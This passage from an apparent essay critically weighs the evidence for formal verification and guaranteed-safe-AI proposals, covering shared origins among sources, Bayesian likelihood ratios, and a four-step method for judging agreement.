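S3 had no instructions to consider formal methods and never referred to its earlier proposals for using Z3. This suggests that it didn't copy one proposal from another. But its proposals all came from the same system and the language models behind it, and Untila acknowledges that Z3 is prominent in those models' training data. The proposals therefore shouldn't count as independent discoveries.

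Untila also chose the theme after looking at the results. The analysis searched 215 specifications for about 50 concepts and counted any that appeared in at least three unrelated groups of products. If the concepts were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing by coincidence, there would be a 92% chance of at least one of the 50 passing. The search produced eleven principles, of which formal verification appeared in the most areas. The word "dashboard" appeared in 172 of the specifications, which probably reflects the system's habits more than anything about safety.

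Untila replies that S3 applied Z3 in areas with no previous work, which suggests reasoning instead of imitation. This would be better evidence if new combinations were rare, but a system that constantly invents products will often combine a familiar tool with a new subject, whether or not the combination is a good idea. To test this, someone could choose formal verification in advance and count how often S3 proposes it for products that don't need it, such as a recipe app. If S3 proposed it as often for those as for other products, its proposals would not be evidence that formal verification is necessary.

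Untila invites others to repeat the observation with different AI systems, but given what Kim and colleagues found, many of those systems would probably share the same habits.

The paper also contains separate evidence about feasibility. Untila built checkers for five of the areas, and they classified all 135 test cases correctly. But the checkers are narrow. The Python checker can't handle loops. The checker for typed commands uses ordinary text matching to look for ten kinds of danger, and Z3 only confirms that the text matching found none.

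### Seven research agendas and one joint paper

Dalrymple and colleagues name seven works, published between 2020 and 2024, as central examples of research on guaranteed safe AI. The works are by Christian Szegedy; Jeannette Wing; Sanjit Seshia and two colleagues; Stuart Russell; Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro; David Dalrymple; and Yoshua Bengio. Everyone named here also co-wrote the paper that lists these works, so the list doesn't show outside groups reaching the same conclusion, though a reader could easily think it does.

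The agreement among the earlier works still deserves some weight, because most of them appeared before the collaboration. According to the paper's acknowledgements, "a key causal factor" in its creation was a meeting at the British government's Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple recognised how similar their plans were. Five of the seven works had already appeared by then. Dalrymple's and Bengio's followed in February 2024, but the two must already have had similar plans when they met.

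So several researchers had reached related ideas before they signed anything together, but even then they weren't fully independent. Russell and Seshia both worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dalrymple credits an earlier proposal by Eric Drexler for the idea of separating specification, problem-solving and checking. They also didn't all make the same claim. Szegedy's 2020 paper was about autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal language. Someone could believe that machines will learn to do this and still doubt that anyone can prove an AI system safe.

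Having 17 authors adds much less weight to the paper than the number suggests, because people who already agree are more likely to write a paper together. Two led the writing, six were core authors and nine were contributing authors, so some may have examined particular claims more closely than others. The author list also doesn't show how many researchers declined to join. The authors thank Hatfield-Dodds, who publicly criticised such proposals in the same year, for contributions and feedback.

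People who wrote the joint paper also wrote or helped to plan five other documents that support work on guaranteed safety: *Provably Safe Systems*, both plans for the British programme, Ammann's reply to critics and the Singapore Consensus. The six documents come largely from one group, so they aren't independent sources. Readers can still judge the arguments on their merits, but they can't count each repetition as new support.

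### Wanting proofs and being able to produce them

Like the workshop's importance ratings, agreement that proofs are desirable is weak evidence about whether anyone can produce them. Suppose researchers would call for more work on proofs 90% of the time if proofs were feasible and 80% of the time if they were not. Each call would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.125 in favor of feasibility, so six independent calls would only roughly double the odds, raising a 50% belief that proofs are feasible to 67%.

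Dalrymple and colleagues also write that more limited goals, such as verified sensors and remote kill switches, may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. Anyone who cites the paper to support the claim that proofs are feasible should therefore specify the kind of proof.

Concessions can be more informative than endorsements. Hatfield-Dodds had some reason to deny that proofs help with ordinary software but didn't, and Ammann and Omohundro had some reason to promise proofs about the inner workings of large language models but didn't. They would have been less likely to concede these points if they had doubted them.

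A working example can outweigh many opinions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will publish a proof for a certain kind of program within two years if verifying such programs is feasible, and a 0.1% chance that a faulty proof will get past the checker if it is not. A published proof would then multiply the odds of feasibility by 300, a larger factor than ten independent endorsements would give in the first example.

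### How to weigh agreement

These four steps can help a reader decide how much a group of sources adds.

1. **State the exact claim.** "Formal verification works for AI" could mean that someone can prove a payment gate keeps to its limit, or that someone can prove a language model never lies. A source that supports the first claim should not count towards the second. The claim should also make clear whether it concerns what people want or what they can do, and by when.

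2. **Trace shared origins.** Look for common authors, funders, experiments and data, and for AI systems that use the same models or learned from similar text. Steratore, for example, worked on two of the expert studies. Treat sources with a shared origin as roughly one source, unless each adds an observation of its own.

3. **Ask what each source would have said if the claim were false.** A company that sells verification would probably praise it either way, so its praise is weak evidence. Galois' doubts about verifying most machine-learning models are more informative, because Galois sells verification too. If an AI is the source, one can put the opposite claim to it and see whether it agrees with that too.

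4. **Prefer agreement across different kinds of evidence.** A proof can have the wrong specification, and a test can miss a rare input, but these failures have different causes. The middle stage of CompCert, for example, has both a proof and years of random testing in its favour. A mistake in the proof would not have stopped the tests from exposing a bug, so the tests add more than another expert's opinion of the proof would.
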